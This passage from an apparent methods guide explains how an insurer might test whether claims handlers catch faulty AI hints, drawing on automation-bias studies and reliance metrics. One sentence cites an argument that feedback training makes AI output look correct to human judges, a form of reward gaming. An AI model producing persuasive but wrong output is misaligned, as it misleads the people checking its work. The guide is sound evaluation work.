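Counterbalancing removes the effect of practice only if practice helps equally whichever order people work in. Suppose that groups 3 and 4 learn a rule from the AI's hints and then use it in their unaided session, where they score 6 points more than the table shows. Their differences fall to −6 and 6, and the average over all four groups drops from 10 points to 7. This effect of one condition on behaviour in the next is called carry-over.

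The first sessions are free of it, because nobody has switched conditions yet. In the example, the two groups that start with AI average 83% and the two that start unaided average 73%, which gives the correct difference of 10 points. However, this comparison is less precise because it is between different people.

In a faulty-hint test, carry-over is most likely to come from a fault that a participant notices. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool's results from drawing ten diagrams, including one, three or five failures. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. The researchers withheld the results of the new diagrams until the end so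 that participants would not learn from them while bidding.

Suspicion may also wear off quickly. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a faultless task came in between. These numbers are small, so the speed of the decline is uncertain. Testers should still wait until the whole test is over to tell participants how they did, and should record what each person saw just before each faulty hint.

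Some comparisons don't suit a crossover. If the insurer wants to know whether handlers check less when faults are rare, it should use separate groups. A handler who has just seen one hint in five fail will approach the next session differently from one who has seen one in fifty fail. Reversing the order for half the handlers would not cancel this, because bad experiences may have a stronger lasting effect than good ones, as they seemed to in the Microsoft tests of email features.

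### Physicians with sound or faulty advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues compared two separate groups of physicians. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, which are short written descriptions of a patient. They could consult a ChatGPT-4o recommendation for each one, along with their usual reference sources. Half the physicians, chosen at random, got the model's recommendations unchanged. The other half got recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six vignettes. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the reasoning and the diagnosis.

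The group with unchanged advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with partly faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Both groups diagnosed the same patient vignettes, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the gap.

The average understates the effect of an error, because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If the two groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by 28 points on the vignettes that contained them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted the advice. If the errors had no effect on the others, the loss among those who consulted it was 28 / 0.7, or 40 points. These estimates are rough, because a physician who caught an error may then have distrusted sound advice, in which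 case some of the loss occurred on the three vignettes with sound advice.

The scoring also affects the size of the gap. The preregistration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gives two points for the best final diagnosis. The trial's entry in a US register, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, gives 18, and one point for most other items. When Qazi and colleagues scored the final diagnosis alone, the gap was 18.3 points, larger than the gap in the total, so a lighter weight for the diagnosis would probably have produced a smaller total gap. An insurer that gives part marks for a handler's reasoning should therefore set the weights before the test.

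The trial gives good evidence that errors in the advice made physicians' answers worse. It had no unaided group, so it can't show whether physicians with partly faulty advice did worse than they would have with none. To test the same physicians in both conditions, the researchers would have needed a second set of vignettes matched to these six, because physicians would remember the cases they had already diagnosed.

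### Pathologists who read every case twice

Guo and colleagues instead used the same cases for both conditions. Eight pathologists at a hospital in Guangzhou each read the same 658 cases twice, once with the AI's predicted label on the screen and once without it, which produced 5,264 pairs of readings. Two senior and two junior pathologists, assigned at random, began with the AI, and the other four began without it. They all waited four weeks between rounds so that they would remember less, then read the cases in a new order. The pathologists were right 91.7% of the time with AI and 83.2% without.

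Reading the same cases twice matches difficulty perfectly, but people may remember them. Guo and colleagues found no significant difference in the AI's benefit between the two rounds (p = 0.18), though with eight readers they could easily have missed a moderate one. Their more convincing check used only the first-round readings, when nobody had seen any case before. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 2.48 times as high with AI in those readings, compared with 2.31 times in the full analysis.

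The confidence interval for that figure, from 2.13 to 2.51, is too narrow to generalize to other pathologists, because it treats the 5,264 pairs as independent even though they come from only eight people. But all eight improved with AI. If the AI made no difference and each person was equally likely to get better or worse, the chance of all eight improving would be 1 in 256.

The researchers planted no faults. The AI's label was wrong in 120 of the readings (15 cases, each seen by eight people), and the pathologist's diagnosis matched the wrong label in 93 of them (77.5%). The crossover let Guo and colleagues compare each of those 93 readings with the same pathologist's answer for the same case without AI. That answer was also wrong in 81 of them, so the 77.5% match rate alone overstates over-reliance. In the other 12, the pathologist was right without AI and wrong with it.

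Both 77.5% and 0.2% (12 of 5,264 readings) are misleading measures of the danger. The pathologists were right without AI in at most 39 of the 120 readings, since they were wrong in at least 81. The wrong labels coincided with the loss of 12 of those right answers, or at least 31%. The total harm was small because the AI was seldom wrong, and mostly on cases the pathologists also got wrong. If a later version made its mistakes on easier cases, the harm could grow even at the same fault rate, though fifteen cases are too few to estimate by how much.

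Qazi and colleagues could not have made this calculation for individual physicians, because no physician diagnosed a vignette under both conditions. The insurer's crossover with matched sets is in between, because it shows how each handler does unaided on similar claims, but not on the claim where a hint misled them.

### Who should take part

The insurer's promise concerns handlers with at least six months' experience, so those are the people to recruit. Members of the public cost less to recruit and can show whether a button is confusing, but they only sometimes behave like professionals in catching faults. Viñas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. algorithms*, found that physicians, too, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. By contrast, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which laypeople and clinicians responded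 differently to an AI's advice, and clinicians showed some resilience to its errors. The two groups did different diagnostic tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Physicians also deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before making up their own minds.

Experience within a profession matters too, but a test with only correct hints can hide its effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

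| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups' results are similar in the first column. In the second, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of the mammograms wrong. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found four other studies that related experience to performance, and their results disagreed. The insurer should therefore spread new and long-serving handlers evenly over the four groups and report their results separately, because an average can hide differences between them. In the pathology trial, accuracy rose by 12.5 points among junior pathologists and by 4.4 among senior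 ones.

There is little support for recruiting people who use AI a lot on the theory that they know its weaknesses. In the coding study, advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the silent faults and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of AI training and still did worse with faulty advice, though the study had no untrained group, so the effect of the training is unknown.

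Experience with AI may help in other ways. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) reports that fluent users run into more failures than novices, perhaps partly because they attempt harder tasks, but that 59% of their failures are visible. Some of that advantage may come from skill in choosing and phrasing requests, which a claims handler cannot use when given a ready-made hint on an assigned claim.

Skill in the task doesn't guarantee that someone will catch a fault either. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes a small study in which people analysed data with AI. Those who knew the subject understood the resulting work more than twice as well on average as those who didn't. Yet three of the eight experts and five of the 12 novices could not say whether the dataset recorded which employees had left. Job titles and years of service are therefore only a rough guide to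 who will catch a fault. The insurer can measure skill more directly by giving every handler a few claims to handle without the AI, then dividing strong and weak performers evenly among the groups.

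## Making the faulty hints

Because the faults rotate among the insurer's 40 claims, every claim needs two hints, one right and one faulty, and each handler sees at most one of them. The team must therefore create 40 faults. For each, it must choose a source, a kind of mistake, how much damage the mistake does, how believable it is and whether handlers can detect it from the screen. It must also decide how often and in what order handlers meet the faults. These choices can shift the miss rate by tens of percentage points, so a careless team's results may reflect little more than the faults it chose.

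### Real, edited or generated faults

The most realistic faults are the AI's own, because researchers don't have to invent them. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers assess 60 mammography cases with and without a commercial AI tool, which had missed a cancer in 14 cases and marked healthy tissue in another 14. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers working alone found a median of 71% of the cancers that the tool had missed. With the tool, they found 39%.

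But the cases that an AI gets wrong may also be hard for people. Readers working alone correctly cleared only 21% of the healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked. A team that compared results on these cases with results on ordinary ones would blame the AI for mistakes caused by the cases' difficulty. Chen's team instead compared each reader's results on the same cases with and without the tool. The insurer would also have too few real errors, because its AI is wrong on 10% of claims and would supply only about four of the 40 faults.

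Editing hints by hand lets the team put a fault on any claim. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues gave six breast radiologists 200 mammograms with AI recommendations. Each recommendation was a category on a standard breast imaging scale. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers moved 30% of the recommendations by one category, enough to make them wrong but not obviously wrong. Because they made the changes themselves, they knew exactly where each fault was and how large it was.

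Editing a hint to make it faulty can leave traces. The editor may change a date but forget to change a sum that depends on it, or may write more bluntly than the AI does. Handlers can then spot the fault without opening the policy, and the log will show a high catch rate with few opened documents. As a precaution, the same editor can reword a harmless detail in every correct hint, so that editing alone doesn't distinguish the two versions.

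A language model can produce faults faster than a person can. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a system that used one to add faults to the replies of chatbots that students were building. A second model graded each student's instructions to the chatbot, and if any grade was low, the system rewrote the reply to be materially wrong while keeping its fluency and style. Students could not switch this off, and nothing on the screen revealed it. This suited a lesson but would spoil a test, because students who wrote worse instructions received more faults. The insurer should generate its faults beforehand and have a person read each one, since a model told to make one mistake may make two or none.

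The insurer can combine the three sources. If it tested the AI on 1,000 old claims, it has about 100 real errors. It can sort these by type, have a model draft similar errors for the 40 claims in the test, and edit the drafts by hand. For the few test claims that the AI got wrong, the team can keep the real error and write the correct hint itself.

### The kind of mistake

A wrong verdict with no reasons is the easiest fault to make and to score. However, a handler can reject it on a hunch, so a rejection is weak evidence that the handler checked it. If handlers reject correct hints on similar claims just as often, they are probably guessing.

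An omission leaves out a fact that would change the verdict, such as an amendment adding a driver to the policy. It gives the handler no false statement to doubt, and the mammography results suggest that this can do serious harm. When the tool failed to mark a cancer, readers were far less likely to find it with the tool than without it. False marks didn't have a similar effect. Readers cleared 39% of the wrongly marked healthy cases with the tool, compared with 21% without it. They had all worked without the tool first, so practice may explain some of that improvement, but it can't explain why they found fewer of the unmarked cancers.

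False details can still mislead people with less experience. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study of nine readers in which some cases had AI marks on harmless features, such as a natural widening of an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these cases unremarkable without the AI but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% unremarkable both times. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues report that the mammography readers misled by the omissions had a median of 14 years' experience. Both studies are small, but they give the insurer reason to use both false details and omissions in its faulty hints.

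Omissions are not always harder for people to catch than errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed patient messages drafted by an AI. They caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors.

An omission or a false detail is useful for the insurer's main measure only if it leads to the wrong verdict. If the missing amendment doesn't affect the verdict, a handler who accepts the hint will still decide correctly, and the team will wrongly record that the handler caught the fault.

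The AI can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) included such cases in an experiment with 193 people, who chose one of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. The automated adviser sometimes ignored a hazard or miscalculated its effect, yet still recommended the right vehicle. Participants had to state which vehicle they wanted and whether the adviser's information was accurate. Without the second answer, the researchers could not have told who had noticed the error.

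The insurer's promise is about wrong decisions, so all 40 faults must lead to a wrong verdict. The team can also add a few claims where the verdict is right but the reasons are wrong, ask handlers about the reasons, and leave these claims out of the miss rate.

### Severity and plausibility

Larger errors are easier to notice. *EduPanel* (2026) describes experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts disagreed with 29% of the ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. They also disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings. They seldom changed their own ratings afterwards.

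A tester could get quite different results from the same experts by changing the mixture of error sizes. If 80% of the errors were of two points and the rest were evenly divided among the other sizes, the experts would catch about 33% overall. If 80% were of four points, they would catch 51%. The insurer should report results for each error size as well as the average, and base the mixture on the AI's real errors.

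A small error can do more damage than a large one. A date that is wrong by one day can cost a customer the whole payment, while a badly misspelled name may cost nothing. People may not separate the size of an error from the damage it does. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, asked participants to rate a simulated AI that was supposed to highlight everyone near a railway line. Where those people stood relative to the tracks influenced the ratings most, even though she had told participants that the AI could not judge danger. Handlers may likewise check a hint about a large payment more carefully, so the team should record the sum at stake for every fault.

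To control how plausible the AI's errors were, Müller made all its results by hand and grouped 48 image sequences into 16 sets of three similar scenes. Within each set, one scene had perfect highlights, one had a plausible miss and one had an implausible miss, and she rotated these versions among participants. A miss counted as plausible if the missed person was harder to see than others in the same scene or sequence. The insurer can compare possible errors for one claim in the same way. If cover started on 5 March, giving the date as 1 March is a more plausible error than giving a date ten years earlier.

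A handler who notices an implausible fault may start to doubt correct hints on later claims. If handlers catch nearly every fault and then reject more correct hints than before, the faults are probably too crude. A fault is too subtle if experienced people cannot agree that the hint is wrong, because a handler who accepts it has not clearly made a mistake.

### Silent or visible

The insurer has promised that handlers will catch silent faults, so these must make up the main test. Visible faults test whether handlers can take over when the AI stops working, which is a separate question. Averaging the two results would make handlers look better at checking than they are.

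Visible faults can also briefly alert people to silent ones, as they did in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues. The insurer can avoid this by introducing visible faults only after the handler has finished the last claim with a silent one.

The product may flag a fault that the team meant to be silent. For example, if the claims program compares dates automatically, it may put a warning next to the date that the team has changed. The team should therefore load every faulty hint into the real interface before the test and check the screen for warnings. If they miss one, handlers will probably catch that fault unusually often and within seconds.

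### Checking the faults

Each fault should pass three checks. First, two senior handlers who have not seen the edits receive a mix of right and faulty hints with the full claim files. Each separately marks every hint as right or wrong and points to the evidence. The team keeps a fault only if both handlers find it and neither finds another fault in the same hint. The team also has to replace any hint meant to be right that both mark as wrong.

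An AI is a poor substitute for these experts, particularly for omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best found 71 errors and the worst 30. Together they found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions.

The second check is whether people can solve the claim. The pilot without AI showed how many of 20 handlers decided each claim correctly, but a handler can sometimes reach the right decision without looking at the fact affected by the fault. The team can give the faulty hint to five handlers from outside the main test, tell them it may be wrong and ask them to find out whether it is in the usual time. If only one succeeds, the evidence is probably too hard to find, and a miss in the main test would not show that the handler had failed to check. If all five succeed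 but most handlers in the main test do not, a lack of checking is a more likely explanation.

The third check is whether the faults resemble the AI's own. A handler who invents mistakes will probably think of mistakes that colleagues make. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do research, their errors may not resemble human errors, and that training on human feedback favours output that looks correct to human judges. If the same is true when AI works on claims, the faults a handler invents will be too easy to catch.

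To test whether the planted faults resemble real ones, the team can mix 20 of each and ask someone who knows the feature to sort them. Someone who is guessing will get 26 or more of the 40 right only about 4% of the time, so a score that high suggests that the planted faults differ in some noticeable way. A lower score is only weak evidence that they match, because someone who sorts 60% of faults correctly on average would still score below 26 about two times out of three.

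Each fault should resemble a real error, and the mix of faults should match the mix of real errors. If 50 of the 100 real errors are misapplied rules, 30 are omissions and 20 are invented details, the 40 faults should include 20 misapplied rules, 12 omissions and 8 invented details. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how the errors in his benchmark compare with those in real papers. The insurer's result would have the same uncertainty if the insurer had no collection of real errors.

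### The fault rate in the mammography experiment

Each handler in the insurer's test sees 20 hints, four of them faulty. This is twice the natural fault rate, so the team gets twice as many chances to see what a handler does with a faulty hint. However, handlers may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues used a still higher rate in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), an experiment with 27 radiologists. After ten correct suggestions, 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The wrong suggestions misled even the very experienced radiologists, and cut the accuracy of the inexperienced from about 80% to 20%. When the suggested category was too high, the inexperienced also strayed further from the right answer than the very experienced, with average bias scores of 4.0 and 1.2 respectively. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023)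 adds that the very experienced group had only five radiologists, and that average reading time fell as the session went on.

The experiment is good evidence that experienced professionals follow wrong suggestions, but its 30% fault rate limits what else it can show. If behaviour did not depend on the fault rate, faults would lower inexperienced radiologists' overall accuracy by 18 percentage points at a rate of 30%, but by only 3 points at 5%. Behaviour probably does depend on the rate, so accuracy on faulty suggestions may also be different in a clinic. Radiologists who see an error every few minutes have more reason to be careful, but the ten correct suggestions at the start may have made them more trusting. Every radiologist saw those ten, so the results can't separate the two effects. The "AI" was also fictitious. The experiment included no unaided reading of the same mammograms, so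 it can't show how many of the errors the radiologists would have made anyway.

Later experiments dealt with some of these problems. Pesapane and colleagues added an unaided reading but kept the rate of altered advice at 30%. Radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of the 180 readings (36.1%) in which they saw it before deciding. The researchers caution that this rate of altered advice is far above the error rate of a deployed system, and that the study shows the direction of the bias but not how often it would occur in screening. Chen's team used real errors, but 28 of its 60 cases (47%) contained one.

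In the first experiment in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 94 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with predictions from face-matching software that was right about 93% of the time. The researchers kept this rate, which made the test closer to natural use, so each participant saw ten or eleven wrong predictions among 144. When participants believed that the software was 95% accurate, their odds of answering correctly were about one-seventh as high with a wrong prediction as with a right one. Some of that gap may arise because the photographs the software got wrong were also harder for people.

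This design is practical because face pairs take only seconds to judge. A handler who spends five or six minutes on each claim would need at least 12 hours for 144 claims.

What testers say about a feature's accuracy also affects how well people work with it. Kokje and colleagues described the same software as 95% accurate and 70% accurate in different parts of an experiment. When people believed the lower figure, their odds of being right were about 1.4 times what they were under the higher figure if the software's prediction was wrong, but 0.83 times if it was right. The insurer should therefore describe the feature in the test exactly as it will at release. It should first get handlers' consent to a session in which some hints may be wrong.

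### Steady, changing and rare faults

Experiments that began in the 1990s on the effects of a system's earlier reliability suggest that a steady fault rate can itself make people less watchful. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults fly a simple simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. There were 16 malfunctions in every ten minutes, and participants had to catch those that the system missed. For some participants, the system caught the same number in every ten-minute period, either 14 or nine. For others, it alternated between 14 and nine from one period to the next.

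In the first ten minutes, people with steady and changing systems did not differ significantly in how many failures they caught. In every later period, those with the changing system caught significantly more, and after 40 minutes they were catching over 80%, while those with a steady system still caught far fewer. Whether the steady system caught 14 malfunctions or nine made no significant difference. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported a similar result with 40 people, but found that when watching the gauges was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently whatever the system's reliability.

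A 20-minute trial in which the insurer's handlers do nothing but check hints would therefore probably make them look better at it than they are in real work. The test should last as long as a normal stretch of work and include the letters and phone notes that also need their attention. The fault rate should be roughly even through the session, unless the real feature's accuracy varies.

These experiments do not show that the rate is unimportant, because failures were frequent even at the higher reliability, with one to catch every five minutes on average. Gegoff and colleagues compared advice that was reliable on 65% of missions with advice reliable on 90%. Among people whose display explained the adviser's calculations in detail, those with the less reliable adviser correctly rejected 76% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 65% for those with the more reliable one. The rate made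 no difference with a less detailed display, and the overall effect was not significant, so this is modest support for the idea that people check less when faults are rarer.

Stronger evidence comes from work in which people look for rare things without an AI. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of them on average. As cancerous cells became more common, students missed them less often but raised more false alarms. At the 10% rate, combining several students' answers by majority vote increased the misses, because individual students already missed more than half of the cancerous cells on average.

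The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a commercial labelling platform. They kept the share of cancerous cells at 20% in the images to be labelled, but varied it in the images on which people received feedback. When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, people missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells. When half were cancerous, people missed fewer but raised more false alarms, because the feedback had changed what they expected to see.

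Applying this to faulty hints is an inference, because the labellers were looking for rare cancerous cells and had no advice from an AI. A handler looking for an occasional wrong hint seems to be in a similar position. But a labeller has to judge every image, whereas a handler can accept a hint without checking it, so the effect of rarity might be even larger for hints. The practice session should therefore be realistic. If half of the practice hints are wrong and handlers find out which ones, they may enter the test unusually alert.

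A high fault rate can also exaggerate under-reliance. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people in studies of diagnostic aids generally depend more on an aid as it becomes more reliable, but still less than its reliability warrants. Handlers who see many mistakes in the test may therefore reject correct hints that they would accept at work.

The insurer can check its choice by giving a separate, smaller group two faulty hints in 20, the natural rate. Gegoff and colleagues kept 90 of their 120 missions identical for both rates and found that their results held on those missions alone. The insurer should give the smaller group faulty hints that the main group also sees on the same claims, then compare the two groups on those claims. If the smaller group catches fewer of these faults, the main result is too favourable. A two-hour session is too short to test a rate of one in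 fifty, and planting unannounced faults in live claims to study it could harm customers.

### Order and difficulty

People using a new feature have no experience with it, while users of an established one may have seen it be right for weeks. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which people first saw only correct predictions and received feedback on their answers. Afterwards, they relied on the predictions more and made more errors when the predictions were wrong. A test of an established product can therefore start with a run of correct hints, but the run has to be the same length for everyone.

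For the claims test, the team can keep the first three hints right and scatter the four faults at random over the other 17 places. In 58% of such orders, at least two faults would fall in a row. Since noticing one fault may help people catch the next, the team should leave at least one right hint between faults. It should also vary the order between handlers, since a tester using a fixed sequence cannot tell whether people missed a fault because of its kind or its place. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) reports an experiment on writing advice that used a fixed sequence, alternating four sound suggestions with four flawed ones.

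The team must also decide whether to put faults on easy or hard claims. In their diagram experiment, Anthis and colleagues found that this made no significant difference to how much people bid to use the tool, although one might expect mistakes on easy claims to shake confidence more by making the AI look incompetent. The tool failed on one, three or five of ten diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid an average of 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones. The standard error was about one cent, so an effect of three cents is still possible, which is about half the difference in bids between one failure and five.

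Failures on simple diagrams did seem to lower people's general expectations of AI slightly more than failures on complex ones. In an exploratory analysis, participants who rarely read or watched anything about AI also bid less after five failures on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones.

The bids measured how much people wanted to use the tool, not whether they would catch its mistakes, and participants could plainly see which diagrams had failed. So the result gives the insurer no reason to avoid easy claims, but difficulty may still affect whether people catch silent faults. The safest course is to spread the faults over easy and hard claims in the same proportions as the AI's real errors, and to record each claim's difficulty from the pilot.

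### A fault sheet for the claims feature

The team should record every fault on a sheet before the first session. These are three invented entries out of the 40:

| | Claim A07 | Claim B12 | Claim A15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of fault | Misapplied rule | Omission | False detail |
| Source | Real error, moved to this claim | Edited by hand | Drafted by a model, then edited |
| Right hint | Not covered: accident on 3 March, cover began on 5 March | Covered: an amendment in June added the son as a driver | Covered: damage happened in the accident |
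| Faulty hint | Covered: accident on 3 March, cover began on 1 March | Not covered: the original policy does not list the son | Not covered: an earlier invoice shows the same damage |
| Evidence in the file | Start date on the first page of the policy | Amendment, third document | The only invoice is from after the accident |
| Damage if accepted | Insurer pays £2,400 it does not owe | Customer loses £3,100 | Customer loses £900 |
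| Warning on the screen | None | None | None |
| Senior handlers who found the fault | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Correct without AI in the pilot | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Found when told to look | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Every lot of four faults should contain two misapplied rules and at least one omission. The fourth fault is a false detail in eight of the ten lots and a second omission in the other two. This gives the planned totals of 20 misapplied rules, 12 omissions and 8 false details, and prevents one handler from getting all the difficult kinds.

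A separate file lists the order in which each handler saw the claims and what came just before each fault. The people who run the sessions should see neither document, so they cannot give anything away. After the test, the team records the number of handlers who caught each fault. If everyone or no one caught a fault, the team should recheck the screen and the claim file for a warning or an error in the answer key. It should drop a fault only for a reason written down before the test, because removing the ones that handlers missed would make it easy to reach the pass mark.

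## Measuring reliance

The fault sheet lists which hints were wrong, and the log records what each handler did with them. The team still has to choose a formula to measure reliance from these records. Depending on the formula, the same set of handlers' decisions can give an over-reliance figure of 55% or 8%.

Asking handlers how much they relied on the feature cannot replace the log. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their reliance on an AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (*r* = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation.

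### Four hundred decisions

Suppose the insurer tries out its measures in a small study before the main test. Twenty handlers each decide 20 claims, five of which come with a faulty hint (one more than in the main test, to keep the numbers round). For each claim, the handler first decides alone whether the policy covers it, then sees the hint, then gives a final answer. These are the 400 invented results:

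| Hint | First answer | Decisions | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 210 | 207 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 90 | 63 | 27 |
| Faulty | Right | 70 | 42 | 28 |
| Faulty | Wrong | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| **Total** | | **400** | **315** | **85** |

Because every answer is either yes or no, a handler's final answer is right when they accept a right hint or reject a faulty one. The handlers' first answers were right in 280 cases (70%), the hints in 300 (75%) and the final answers in 315 (79%). Handlers did better with the feature than alone, and better than the AI, but they still accepted 55 of the 100 faulty hints.

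They did better than the AI only because faults were more common in the study than in daily work. In daily work, the AI alone would do better, as the earlier calculation showed.

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The simplest measure is how often the final answer matches the hint:

agreement rate = final answers that match the hint / all decisions = (270 + 55) / 400 = 81%

This is weaker evidence of heavy reliance than it looks, because 240 of the first answers (60%) matched the hint before the handler had seen it. Even a handler who never looked at the hints would have a high agreement rate if both the handler and the AI were usually right.

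The switch fraction avoids this by counting only the cases where the first answer and the hint differed:

switch fraction = changes to the hint's answer / first answers that differed from the hint = (63 + 28) / 160 = 57%

The switch fraction does not distinguish the 63 changes that corrected a mistake from the 28 that introduced one. A handler who switched only when the hint was faulty could have the same switch fraction as one who switched only when it was correct.

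For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |hint − first estimate|

If a handler first estimates a repair at £2,000, sees a hint of £3,000 and settles on £2,400, the weight is 400 / 1,000, or 0.4. A handler who went down to £1,600 after seeing the hint would also get 0.4, because the formula measures only the size of the change, not its direction. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the hint, and it doesn't depend on whether £3,000 was correct.

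### Over-reliance and under-reliance rates

These two rates separate right hints from faulty ones:

over-reliance rate = faulty hints accepted / all faulty hints = 55 / 100 = 55%

under-reliance rate = right hints rejected / all right hints = 30 / 300 = 10%

Of the two rates, the over-reliance rate is the relevant one for the insurer's promise, which allowed a miss rate of up to 35%. Testers can also calculate both rates when handlers see the hint immediately, because neither rate requires handlers to answer before seeing the hint.

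*From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) combines the two acceptance rates into a "reliance slope", the share of right hints accepted minus the share of faulty hints accepted. In this example, the slope is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35. Someone who accepts every hint, rejects every hint or decides by tossing a coin has a slope of zero. But a suspicious handler who accepts 45% of right hints and 10% of faulty ones would also have a slope of 0.35, so the team should report the two rates as well.

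Neither rate shows whether the hint changed the handler's answer. Of the 55 faulty hints that handlers accepted, 27 matched a wrong answer the handler had already given. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, consider this a serious gap, especially on ethical grounds. It is worse for an AI to lead a competent person into a mistake than to fail to prevent one the person would have made anyway.

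### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

To close the gap, Schemmer and colleagues ask for an answer before the hint and count only the cases where following or rejecting the hint could change the outcome. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after a right hint. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right first answers that people keep despite a faulty hint:

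RAIR = wrong first answers corrected after a right hint / all wrong first answers that met a right hint = 63 / 90 = 0.70

RSR = right first answers kept despite a faulty hint / all right first answers that met a faulty hint = 42 / 70 = 0.60

Ideally, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) would both be 1. Someone who accepts every hint has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who ignores every hint has the reverse. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) write both measures as sums over cases, scoring each condition 1 if the case meets it and 0 if it doesn't. A team can calculate them from its log in the same way.

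The two rates leave out the 240 decisions in which the hint matched the handler's first answer. If the final answer is also the same, nobody can tell whether the handler relied on the AI or on themselves. In three other cases, the handler's first answer and the hint were both wrong, but the final answer was right. Schemmer and colleagues would treat these as collaboration, which may be valuable but isn't reliance.

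This restriction has a cost. RAIR comes from claims that handlers first got wrong and RSR from claims they first got right, so the two describe different claims and, to some extent, different people. Strong handlers contribute more cases to RSR and weak ones more to RAIR. The numbers also shrink quickly. A handler who sees five faulty hints may have only three or four right first answers to defend, which is too few for an individual score, and even the pooled RSR rests on 70 decisions. (A later section deals with confidence intervals for such rates.)

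### Dermatologists who improved and were misled

A study of physicians shows that a rise in accuracy can leave out much about how people rely on AI. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a system in which a language model searches medical texts and cites the passages it used. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then revise their own.

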